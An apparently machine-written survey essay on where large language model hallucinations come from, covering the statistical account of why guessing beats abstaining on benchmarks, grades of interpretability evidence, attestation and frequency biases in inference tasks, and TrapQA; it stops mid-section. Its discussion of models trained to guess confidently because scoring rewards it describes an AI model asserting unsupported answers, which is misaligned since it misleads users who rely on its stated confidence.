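# Locating the sources of hallucination in large language models: inference tasks, internal states and reasoning traces

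## What counts as the source of a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of text. It hallucinates when it fluently states as fact something that is false or that the text it was given does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

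People who ask where "3 July" came from may have quite different things in mind:

- The training data: the date may be missing from the text the model learned from, or that text may have it wrong.
- Incentives in training: developers may have rewarded the model for guessing and never for "I don't know".
- A missing fact: the date may appear in the training text, and the model still failed to retain it.
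- A known fact left unused: the model may give the right date when someone asks in another way, yet fail to use it here.
- An internal component: some part of the network that ought to block answers about unfamiliar names may not have done so. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes fabricated answers that arise this way.
- A wrong step of reasoning: a reasoning model writes out intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers, and one false line in the trace can carry through to the end.

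Several of these explanations can be true of the same wrong date. If the training text lacked the birthday and the developers rewarded guessing, either adding the birthday or rewarding abstention would have prevented the error. It therefore makes sense to define the source of a hallucination practically, as anything someone could have changed to prevent the error, and to expect some errors to have more than one source.

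### Errors about the world and errors about a text

A model can be wrong about the world or wrong about a document it has been given. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for support from the supplied text, and they point out that an answer can have either one without the other. For example, a user might paste in an article that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia and ask what the article gives as the capital. The answer "Jeddah" would be faithful to the article but false, and the article wouldn't support "Riyadh", the actual capital.

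If the prompt contained the needed fact, a gap in the training data cannot fully explain the hallucination. This is one reason experimenters like to supply the text themselves.

Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for a similar split, but their definitions vary. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source document and extrinsic if it adds something the document does not contain, even something true. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Kalai and colleagues also use "intrinsic" for contradicting the prompt, but they use "extrinsic" for contradicting the training data or external reality, so a true addition would not count.

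*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts some correct answers as hallucinations. It uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a true statement that the model reached by flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. Most people would not call a true answer a hallucination, but the category is useful because scoring only the answers would not reveal these faults.

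Surveys mostly sort causes by the stage of development at which a defect can enter. Alansari and Luqman use six stages: data collection, architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference (running the finished model). *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses three: data, training and inference. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes errors caused by how the user wrote the prompt from those caused by the model itself.

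These classifications are reasonable, but they are less help with a particular wrong answer. Lamba and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote fluent but fabricated prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts. They name gaps in the data, mismatched training and the way the model generates text as possible reasons. This case could fit all three of their categories, and they accept that the categories overlap.

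### The statistical account

Kalai and colleagues offer the best-developed general explanation of why hallucinations exist at all. It has two halves, one for each phase of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. One might expect that a model fed only true statements would produce only true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise, by comparing the generation of statements with the easier task of judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Build a test in which half the items come from the training text, all of it valid, and half are errors picked at random. Then use the language model as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

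error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The model generates each error it wrongly accepts with a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, which is at least twice that error's share of the test, 1/(2|E|). For valid statements that the model wrongly rejects, the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for only a little of that probability (at most |V|/|E|), so the rest must belong to errors. The term δ measures how far the model departs from calibration at the cutoff. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

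The bound is informative for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate for such facts should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

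After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from asserting falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination at this stage by incentives. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always does at least as well as abstaining. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know".

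A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model generate two answers, check whether they agreed, and abstain if they didn't. This simple fix reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, with the equivalent of one point off for each error, the fix raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

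The experiment is good evidence about which fixes will raise leaderboard scores, but weaker evidence that leaderboards cause hallucination, because it compares scoring rules on finished models and does not train a model under each rule. The causal claim depends on the argument about guessing, which is strong.

A rival claim is that no training regime could solve the problem. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a proof that hallucination is inevitable for any computable language model, whatever its architecture or data. Kalai and colleagues reply that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Much of this dispute seems to depend on whether abstaining counts as a failure. Li and colleagues define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable ones for that question. Under this definition,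 every model with limits hallucinates if "I don't know" is outside the set, but none has to if it is included.

The statistical account gives a bound on error rates that holds for any architecture, so it can't be used to find which computation failed in an individual case, such as when DeepSeek-V3 wrote "3 July". The bound also applies to a calibrated model straight after pretraining, but DeepSeek-V3 had been trained further before it answered the question.

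### From scoring answers to examining the process

Another example from Kalai and colleagues shows why each hallucination needs its own investigation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model probably gets this wrong because it receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and not letter by letter. The training data isn't missing a fact, as it might be for a birthday. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out in its trace and reliably gets 1. A grader marks both the birthday and the letter count as wrong, but the remedy for one would not fix the other.

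*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons a model's answer may be marked wrong. The model may overlook a premise buried in a long prompt, repeat a popular falsehood, skip a needed inference in a question that takes several steps, or ignore an explicit constraint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that right answers can also have different causes. Two models can respond identically to every test question while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails on new material. Leaked test questions add to this problem, because a model can then score well from memory.

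Because of these problems, researchers began to look at the process as well as the answer. But Barez and colleagues warn that explanations of a model's internals are often incomplete and scale poorly to large models, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behavior. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most of the successes so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. In real use, hallucinations often occur in long, open-ended answers.

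### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers.

In each layer, attention heads first move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Kalai's birthday is", they can move information about the name to "is", the last token before the date. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each token separately. Its units, called feed-forward neurons, each add their own fixed pattern to the token's list of numbers, with a strength that depends on how active the neuron is.

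Attention heads and neurons add to each token's list of numbers without replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model needed several of these rounds to write "3 July". The conversion into probabilities works the same way whether the earlier layers retrieved a date or only something in the format of a date.

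Researchers with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal activity, which lets researchers also use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be correct, from hidden states or neuron activity. An intervention is a change researchers make to the internal activity or the reasoning text to see whether the output changes. For example, they might set some neurons to zero or copy in values from a run on a different question.

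Researchers usually score a probe or other detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about the source of an error varies widely in strength. The weakest useful evidence is predictive, showing only that a signal correlates with the error. Interventional evidence is stronger because it shows that changing the signal changes the error. Evidence of uniqueness is stronger still, but much rarer, because it must show that changing any other part of the model would have less effect on the error.

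Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) supply much of the reasoning behind this ordering in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, on which a correlation alone never justifies a claim about what a change would do. They complain that researchers often describe evidence from a low rung as if it came from a higher one. They write that even a successful intervention is "not yet a unique localisation" of the behavior.

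An invented example shows how the grades of evidence differ. Suppose a probe can read from a hidden state whether a person's name is rare. Models get the birthdays of obscure people wrong more often, so the probe predicts errors well, with an AUROC of, say, 0.85. But if the model never stored the date, overwriting the hidden state so that the name registers as common still leaves the answer wrong. The probe detected the name's rarity, which is correlated with the missing date, and changing it does not supply the date. If changing some other signal turns "3 July" into "I don't know", that is interventional evidence. But if changing any of five other signals works equally well, the experiment has not identified a single place where the error begins.

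Something similar happens in real models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 selected feed-forward neurons while the model answered the easier first step ("Simba"), then copied them into its run on the full question. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, this switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 10 of 11 such questions. Copying the values of 12 random neurons never did. So far this is solid interventional evidence, though it concerns errors that the experimenter induced.

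Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Often a handful of neurons was enough to flip the answer. Among the questions that the full group could flip, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar result from experiments on small networks, where several different circuits (sets of connected components) each reproduced a network's behavior perfectly. In cases like these, there is no single responsible part for better experiments to find.

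Interventional evidence can also mislead, because the result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activity. In Yavuz's experiments on questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly constant from one question to the next. Although the model needed these neurons, the test gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

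Researchers can intervene without access to the model's internals by changing one feature of the prompt, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the error goes away. Inference tasks, in which the model must draw a conclusion from a supplied text or from facts it can be shown to have learned, work this way.

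## What do inference tasks show about false conclusions?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one statement, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". A model could get this right without reasoning from the premise, because Google's ownership of YouTube comes up often in its training text.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how much models depend on shortcuts like this. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). Newer models have since replaced all three, and none was especially good at the task even then. Without worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored 56.6%, PaLM 61.5% and GPT-3.5 64.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The researchers therefore gave each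 model four worked examples with explanations, which raised LLaMA to 65.0%, PaLM to 80.2% and GPT-3.5 to 74.6%.

### Two shortcuts

Most of the experiments used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis mention the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the phrase that connects them. McKenna and colleagues chose the items with directional entailment, which holds in only one direction. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the second does not entail the first. The dataset includes both orders, so half of the 1,784 test items are true entailments, and a model that relies only on the similarity of the two statements gets half the items wrong.

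At least two biases can help a model do well on such items without understanding them. Attestation bias is the tendency to affirm a conclusion because it resembles something in the training text, regardless of the premise. Relative frequency bias is the tendency to affirm an entailment when the premise's wording is rarer in text than the hypothesis's. "Consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains", so a model relying on relative frequency would get both whiskey items right without understanding either phrase.

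Searching the training text would be the ideal way to measure attestation, but for these models the text was either secret or too large to search. McKenna and colleagues instead showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested for that model.

### The random-premise test

On the original items, GPT-3.5 answered "entails" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of unattested ones. This difference proves little, because a true premise can only entail true conclusions. If the dataset's writers mostly started from true premises, a perfect reasoner would also answer "entails" more often for attested hypotheses.

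McKenna and colleagues got around this by replacing the premise's predicate with a random one, while keeping the names and the hypothesis. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remains "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Living in Texas doesn't make someone a politician, so the right answer changes to "does not entail", although the hypothesis is still true. Since random predicates rarely entail the hypothesis, a model that used only the premise would almost never answer "entails" on this test.

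LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM all often answered "entails" when the premise did not entail the hypothesis. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to make this error when the hypothesis was attested, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 made it on 41.3% of items with attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the individual statements were true helped little. The two rates fell slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the first was still 2.2 times the second.

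These errors differ from the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, where the model probably lacked the right date. Here the model has learned a fact but uses it where the question doesn't call for it, so adding more facts to the training data would not help and might make things worse.

### Changing the names

In the random-premise test, McKenna and colleagues changed the premise but not whether the hypothesis was attested. They only compared hypotheses that already differed in attestation and might differ in other ways too. By the grades of evidence in the previous section, the link between attestation and the errors is so far only predictive.

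A second experiment is closer to an intervention. McKenna and colleagues kept the predicates and replaced the names, so the conclusion still followed but was unlikely to appear in the training text. They used generic labels, real names from the rarest 5% in a large news collection, and real names from the most common 5%. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) later reused the method in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. The table below includes their versions of the George Bush item with rare and common names. The percentages are McKenna and colleagues' results for recall, the share of true entailments that a model accepts.

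| Names | Premise of the example item | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | George Bush was the Governor of Texas | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Generic | Person X was the Governor of location Y | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare | Jan Hus was the Governor of Svaneti | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common | Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

In each case the hypothesis changes to match, for example to "Elon Musk is a politician from Paris". The right answer is always "entails", and giving it requires no knowledge of Musk or Paris. Yet GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% with the original names to 55.3% with common substitutes.

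McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as an index to remembered statements. This would explain why common names impair inference more than rare ones. The training text contains a great deal about Musk and Paris, none of which supports the conclusion, and very little about Svaneti.

GPT-3.5's overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to about 65%, so the fall in recall was not a collapse in its reasoning. Its precision, the share of its "entails" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half of the items are true entailments, the precision and recall figures imply that GPT-3.5 accepted about 56% of the false entailments with the original names and about 25% with the common substitutes. The familiar names therefore seem to have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "entails" on valid and invalid items alike. This is good evidence for attestation bias, but it also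 means that the 92.3% recall with the original names overstates how well GPT-3.5 recognised valid inferences.

The results are less consistent on RTE-1, an older NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences. When common names replaced the original ones, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5%, but PaLM's fell only from 84.0% to 82.0%. LLaMA's recall was higher with rare names than with the original ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that RTE-1 was too hard for LLaMA.

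### Word frequency

To test for relative frequency bias, McKenna and colleagues estimated how often each predicate appears in text by averaging its counts from 1950 to 2019 in Google N-grams, a set of phrase counts from digitized books. They dropped the items whose two predicates were about equally common, which made up a third of the total.

They then combined random premises with generic names, so that the model had neither a valid inference nor a memorable fact to rely on. Without the original names, GPT-3.5 called only two hypotheses in the whole dataset true, and the overall rate of false "entails" answers also fell. This is probably the most direct evidence that names contribute to false conclusions.

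Among the errors that remained, frequency mattered more than it had with the original names, where its effect was only moderate. When the premise's predicate was the rarer of the two, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to answer "entails", GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times. McKenna and colleagues think models use memorized facts when they can and rely more on the pair of predicates when they can't.

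### How much the shortcuts inflate scores

These biases can go unnoticed on a benchmark if they lead to the right answers. McKenna and colleagues therefore split the original Levy/Holt items into those where a bias gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. Attestation bias gives the right answer for "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube", because the conclusion is familiar and follows from the premise. It gives the wrong answer for "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube". That conclusion is just as familiar but doesn't follow, because a company can own something it built itself.

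Scores are normalized so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items that agree with attestation bias and 10.8, close to guessing, on items that oppose it. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. Agreement with the frequency bias made much less difference, about 10 points for each model.

Two other results suggest that remembered facts don't fully explain these large gaps. On RTE-1, PaLM scored 87.1 on the items that agree with attestation bias and 83.4 on those that oppose it, so the bias barely affected the most accurate of the three models on more natural sentences. And when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in Levy/Holt with generic labels, GPT-3.5 still scored 48.3 points lower on the opposing items than on the agreeing ones. Masking the names should have closed the gap if it came only from memories triggered by those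 names, so part of it must come from another difference between the two groups of items, perhaps the predicates themselves.

### Why McKenna and colleagues blame pretraining

LLaMA and PaLM are base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Because all three models show both biases, McKenna and colleagues conclude that the biases come from pretraining and that GPT-3.5's fine-tuning did not correct them.

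The first half of this is convincing. If models show a bias before any fine-tuning, fine-tuning can't be necessary for it. This also counts against attributing these particular errors to later training that rewards guessing, the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

The evidence on what fine-tuning adds is weaker. GPT-3.5 had the highest ratio in the random-premise test, so fine-tuning may have made the bias somewhat worse, but McKenna and colleagues did not test its base model. In early experiments, they found that Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, behaved much like the base models.

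Pretraining is also a very broad explanation, because it covers the text, the training objective and the architecture, and the experiment doesn't separate them. To show that a particular memorized sentence causes a particular false conclusion, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data contains the sentence, but McKenna and colleagues did not train any models.

### Weak points in the design

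The most obvious problem is the measure of attestation. A model may label "ephedrine is used in medicine" true because the training text contained that sentence, or because such statements are usually true of drugs. The test cannot distinguish these cases, so "attested" means only that the model affirms the statement when asked. The attestation and inference questions also both list the affirmative answer as option A. If the wording of a hypothesis makes a model more likely to choose A on both questions, the result would look like attestation bias.

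McKenna and colleagues partly addressed this by using a vote of the three models to label each hypothesis true or false, which should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. The gap between agreeing and opposing items grew slightly for LLaMA and PaLM, but shrank from 74.2 points to 47.3 for GPT-3.5. The effect is still large, but GPT-3.5's original fall from 85.0 to 10.8 seems partly due to the same model supplying both the answers and the labels used to sort them.

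The frequency measure has a similar problem, because its counts come from Google's books rather than the text these models were trained on. McKenna and colleagues call the counts a crude estimate. Errors in the counts would mostly weaken the measured effect of frequency, so the true effect may be larger.

McKenna and colleagues also checked the random premises in the Levy/Holt items by hand. They found that 86.6% did not entail the hypothesis, 3.8% were unclear and 9.6% did entail it, so some of the answers counted as false were correct. If these items are spread evenly over attested and unattested hypotheses, they make the ratios smaller than they should be. They would exaggerate the bias only if they were concentrated among the attested hypotheses, and McKenna and colleagues don't report whether they were.

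The main question is whether these errors are hallucinations in the usual sense, since the model picks one of three options and does not write anything about the world. When it answers that living in Texas entails being a politician from Texas, the conclusion is true, but the premise doesn't support it. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, this is a failure of faithfulness, not of factuality. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the same bias could do harm when a model answers questions from a legal document or a company's rulebook, because it might give an answer it learned elsewhere that the document doesn't support. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

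### Attestation bias in later models

McKenna and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, without giving it worked examples. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 85.1 on items that agree with attestation bias, clearly above the best score possible by guessing (70.3). On items that oppose the bias, it scored 67.6, only a little above the best guessing score (62.0).

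Cheng, Li and colleagues, a group that includes three members of the 2023 team, repeated the random-premise test on four open models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3-70B, and a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. All four answered "entails" more often for attested hypotheses than for unattested ones, with gaps ranging from 19 percentage points for LLaMA-3-70B to 33 for Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5's gap was 22.5 points in 2023. The two studies calculated the gap slightly differently, but there is no sign that the bias went away in the newer models.

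Cheng, Li and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through training. They used entailment graphs, which are collections of rules such as "if a person was assassinated in a place, that person died in that place". A program extracted the rules from news stories without human labels. The researchers filled the rules with random names to create training items like "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London, so Steve Jobs died in London". The premise and the conclusion are both false, but the inference is valid, so a model can't learn to answer these items correctly by recalling facts.

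After fine-tuning on 11,000 such items, half of them valid, all four models showed much less attestation bias:

| Model | Before training | With step-by-step prompting | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The middle column shows results from prompts whose examples include an analysis of the premise and the hypothesis before the answer. These prompts reduced the bias without any training, but they also lowered the models' scores on the original Levy/Holt items.

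As one would expect, training helped more with common substitute names than with rare ones. Before training, all four models did worse with common names, as the 2023 models had. After training, the difference almost vanished. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, went from 61.8 to 71.3 with rare names and from 59.1 to 71.0 with common ones, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. When the researchers shuffled the rules so that the training items taught false entailments in the same format, scores fell to near 50. The models had evidently learned from the content of the rules, not only from the format of the questions.

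This is stronger evidence about the source of the errors than the 2023 study's, because the researchers changed the training and the bias changed with it. But the measure is a difference between two rates, and the difference can shrink while both rates stay high. After training, all four models still gave a false "entails" on roughly 40% or more of the random-premise items with attested hypotheses. Attestation bias can't explain most of those errors if the models made nearly as many on unattested hypotheses.

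### What the training taught about frequency

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, studied the same four models, and their results complicate the earlier positive findings. They split Levy/Holt by whether the frequency rule gives the right answer, and compared the models before and after training on entailment graphs. Random guessing would again score about 50.

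| Model | Rule is right: before | Rule is right: after | Rule is wrong: before | Rule is wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Before training, the models scored 8 to 14 points lower when the rule was wrong. On the normalized scale of the 2023 study, that drop would be roughly 16 to 27 points, compared with about 10 for the older models. This gives no reason to think the bias has faded, but it doesn't show that the bias has grown, because the two papers counted frequencies differently.

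Training widened the gap in all four models, to as much as 25 points in Mistral-7B. Cheng, Wang and Steedman interpret this as greater reliance on frequency. A milder interpretation seems to fit the table better, because most of the widening comes from higher scores where the frequency rule is right. Where the rule is wrong, scores changed by less than three points in either direction, so the gains in the other paper must come largely from items that a frequency rule would also get right.

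In the valid training items made from entailment graphs, the hypothesis's predicate is on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's. In the invalid items, it is about a third as frequent. The random names prevent the model from using remembered facts, but it can still use this difference in frequency to tell valid items from invalid ones.

But the training data may not be the whole explanation. Cheng, Wang and Steedman also fine-tuned two of the models on MNLI and RTE, two standard NLI datasets in which the difference in frequency is small. In MNLI's valid items, hypothesis predicates are only about 5% more frequent than premise predicates. The gap widened here too, but this time because scores fell by about 3 to 4 points where the rule was wrong and barely changed where it was right.

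Following frequency may not always be a mistake either. Many valid inferences go from something specific to something general. Anyone who whispers to a friend also talks to that friend, and "talk" is a more common word than "whisper". Cheng, Wang and Steedman checked pairs of this kind in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that the general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific ones. A model that had learned that specific claims entail general ones would therefore do well on most of the items where the frequency rule gives the right answer.

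Valid inferences towards a rarer word, such as from "bought" to "acquired", can test whether a model responds to the direction of entailment or only to word frequency. All four models do worse on items that go against frequency, but still better than guessing. A model that used only frequency would do much worse than guessing on these items, because it would get the direction wrong nearly every time. So these models seem to have some sensitivity to the direction of entailment, though frequency also biases their answers.

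Other researchers have found similar effects outside NLI. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how an association that is common in pretraining can override the evidence in a prompt. But frequency can affect an answer without being the main cause of the error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), removing a frequency-linked component from a model's final hidden state corrected only a few percent of failures.

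### Using the bias instead of removing it

If models tend to judge whether a conclusion is true instead of whether it follows, one can choose questions for which the two judgments agree, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*.

Suppose the question is whether owning something entails having bought it. The method has a language model change the names in the premise to produce several true statements, such as "Google owns YouTube" and "Google owns Gmail". It then asks about the matching conclusions and combines the answers. Google bought YouTube but built Gmail itself, so a model that only checks facts will reject the second conclusion, and the combined answer will lean against entailment. If an inference is valid, every true premise has a true conclusion, so checking facts gives the right answer each time.

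Liu and colleagues report better overall results on directional entailment and a smaller effect of attestation, but they acknowledge that the method amplifies the frequency bias. Training on entailment graphs had the same side effect, although the two methods have little else in common. Neither changes the predicates in the question, so a model that can no longer rely on remembered facts can still rely on how frequent the predicates are.

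The method is also more useful in practice than for explaining causes, because it works around the model's tendency without changing it.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the random-premise or frequency tests on the leading models of 2026. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a November paper on false attributions of academic work, still cites the original ratios as background. Those ratios describe models that were already old when most current systems came out, so today's models may not have the same biases to the same degree.

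More recent work covers a related problem, the content effect, in which a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid. In an invented example, all cows are mammals and some mammals are brown, so some cows are brown. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the brown mammals could all be bears. Attestation bias would produce the same mistake, although a conclusion can be believable without appearing in the training text.

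One of the 2026 tasks at SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, tested systems for the content effect. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the scoring rewards accuracy and penalizes systems whose verdicts depend on believability. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a system that reached 100% accuracy with no measurable bias on the English problems. On the hardest version, with several languages and distracting extra premises, it reached 89% with a small bias. So training can remove the effect on a narrow set of logical forms, which agrees with the results from entailment graphs. A general-purpose model without this training may still show the effect.

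Prompting still looks less effective than training. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reasoned step by step and were told to ignore whether the statements were realistic, but often ended up defending the believable answer. GPT-3.5 had responded to a similar instruction in much the same way. One possible reason is that models don't separate validity from plausibility well. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that models represent the two in closely aligned ways.

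Models from well after 2023 can also fail to act on evidence they have interpreted correctly. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they receive evidence against it. GPT-5-mini identified that the new evidence weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of such cases, but gave the right entailment answer in only 20.3%. The model kept a conclusion from earlier in the task rather than a fact from its training, so this error is not attestation bias.

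Reasoning models that follow formal rules strictly may be much less prone to attestation bias than GPT-3.5 was. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on problems where formal logic and common sense disagree. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is always true, so the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 entails that if 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside. Most people would reject this inference, but the models nearly always accepted it. They were also close to perfect on ordinary problems where logic and common sense agree. However, Ozeki and colleagues did not test whether the models wrongly infer a familiar fact from a premise that doesn't support it. Until someone tests this on current models, the size of their attestation bias is unknown.

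## Do models lack the facts, or fail to use them?

In the inference tasks, models relied on remembered facts when the questions didn't require them. Models also sometimes fail to use a fact they have learned when a question does require it.

One way to find such errors is to ask the model the hard question, then ask separately for each fact needed to answer it. If the model gets the facts wrong too, it may lack them. If it gets them all right, the error is a knowledge-deployment failure, and more training data about those facts probably wouldn't have prevented it.

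In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors that models make because they lack the knowledge from errors they make despite having it, and found that the second kind was common. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes a test of this distinction in clinical inference. Each main item comes with one statement that applies the medical knowledge correctly and one that doesn't.

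TrapQA, from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong, Bai and colleagues, July 2026), applies the method to models from four leading developers. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both men fit the description except that Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model then answers whether each man won the prize. If it gets both right but chose Einstein, it failed to use facts it can state.

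### How TrapQA was built

Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, listing details such as their fields, awards and education. They removed the names and used an OpenAI model to turn each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles got similar numbers. They then selected the 2,958 most similar pairs, after lowering the similarity scores of pairs with sparse profiles, which can look alike by accident.

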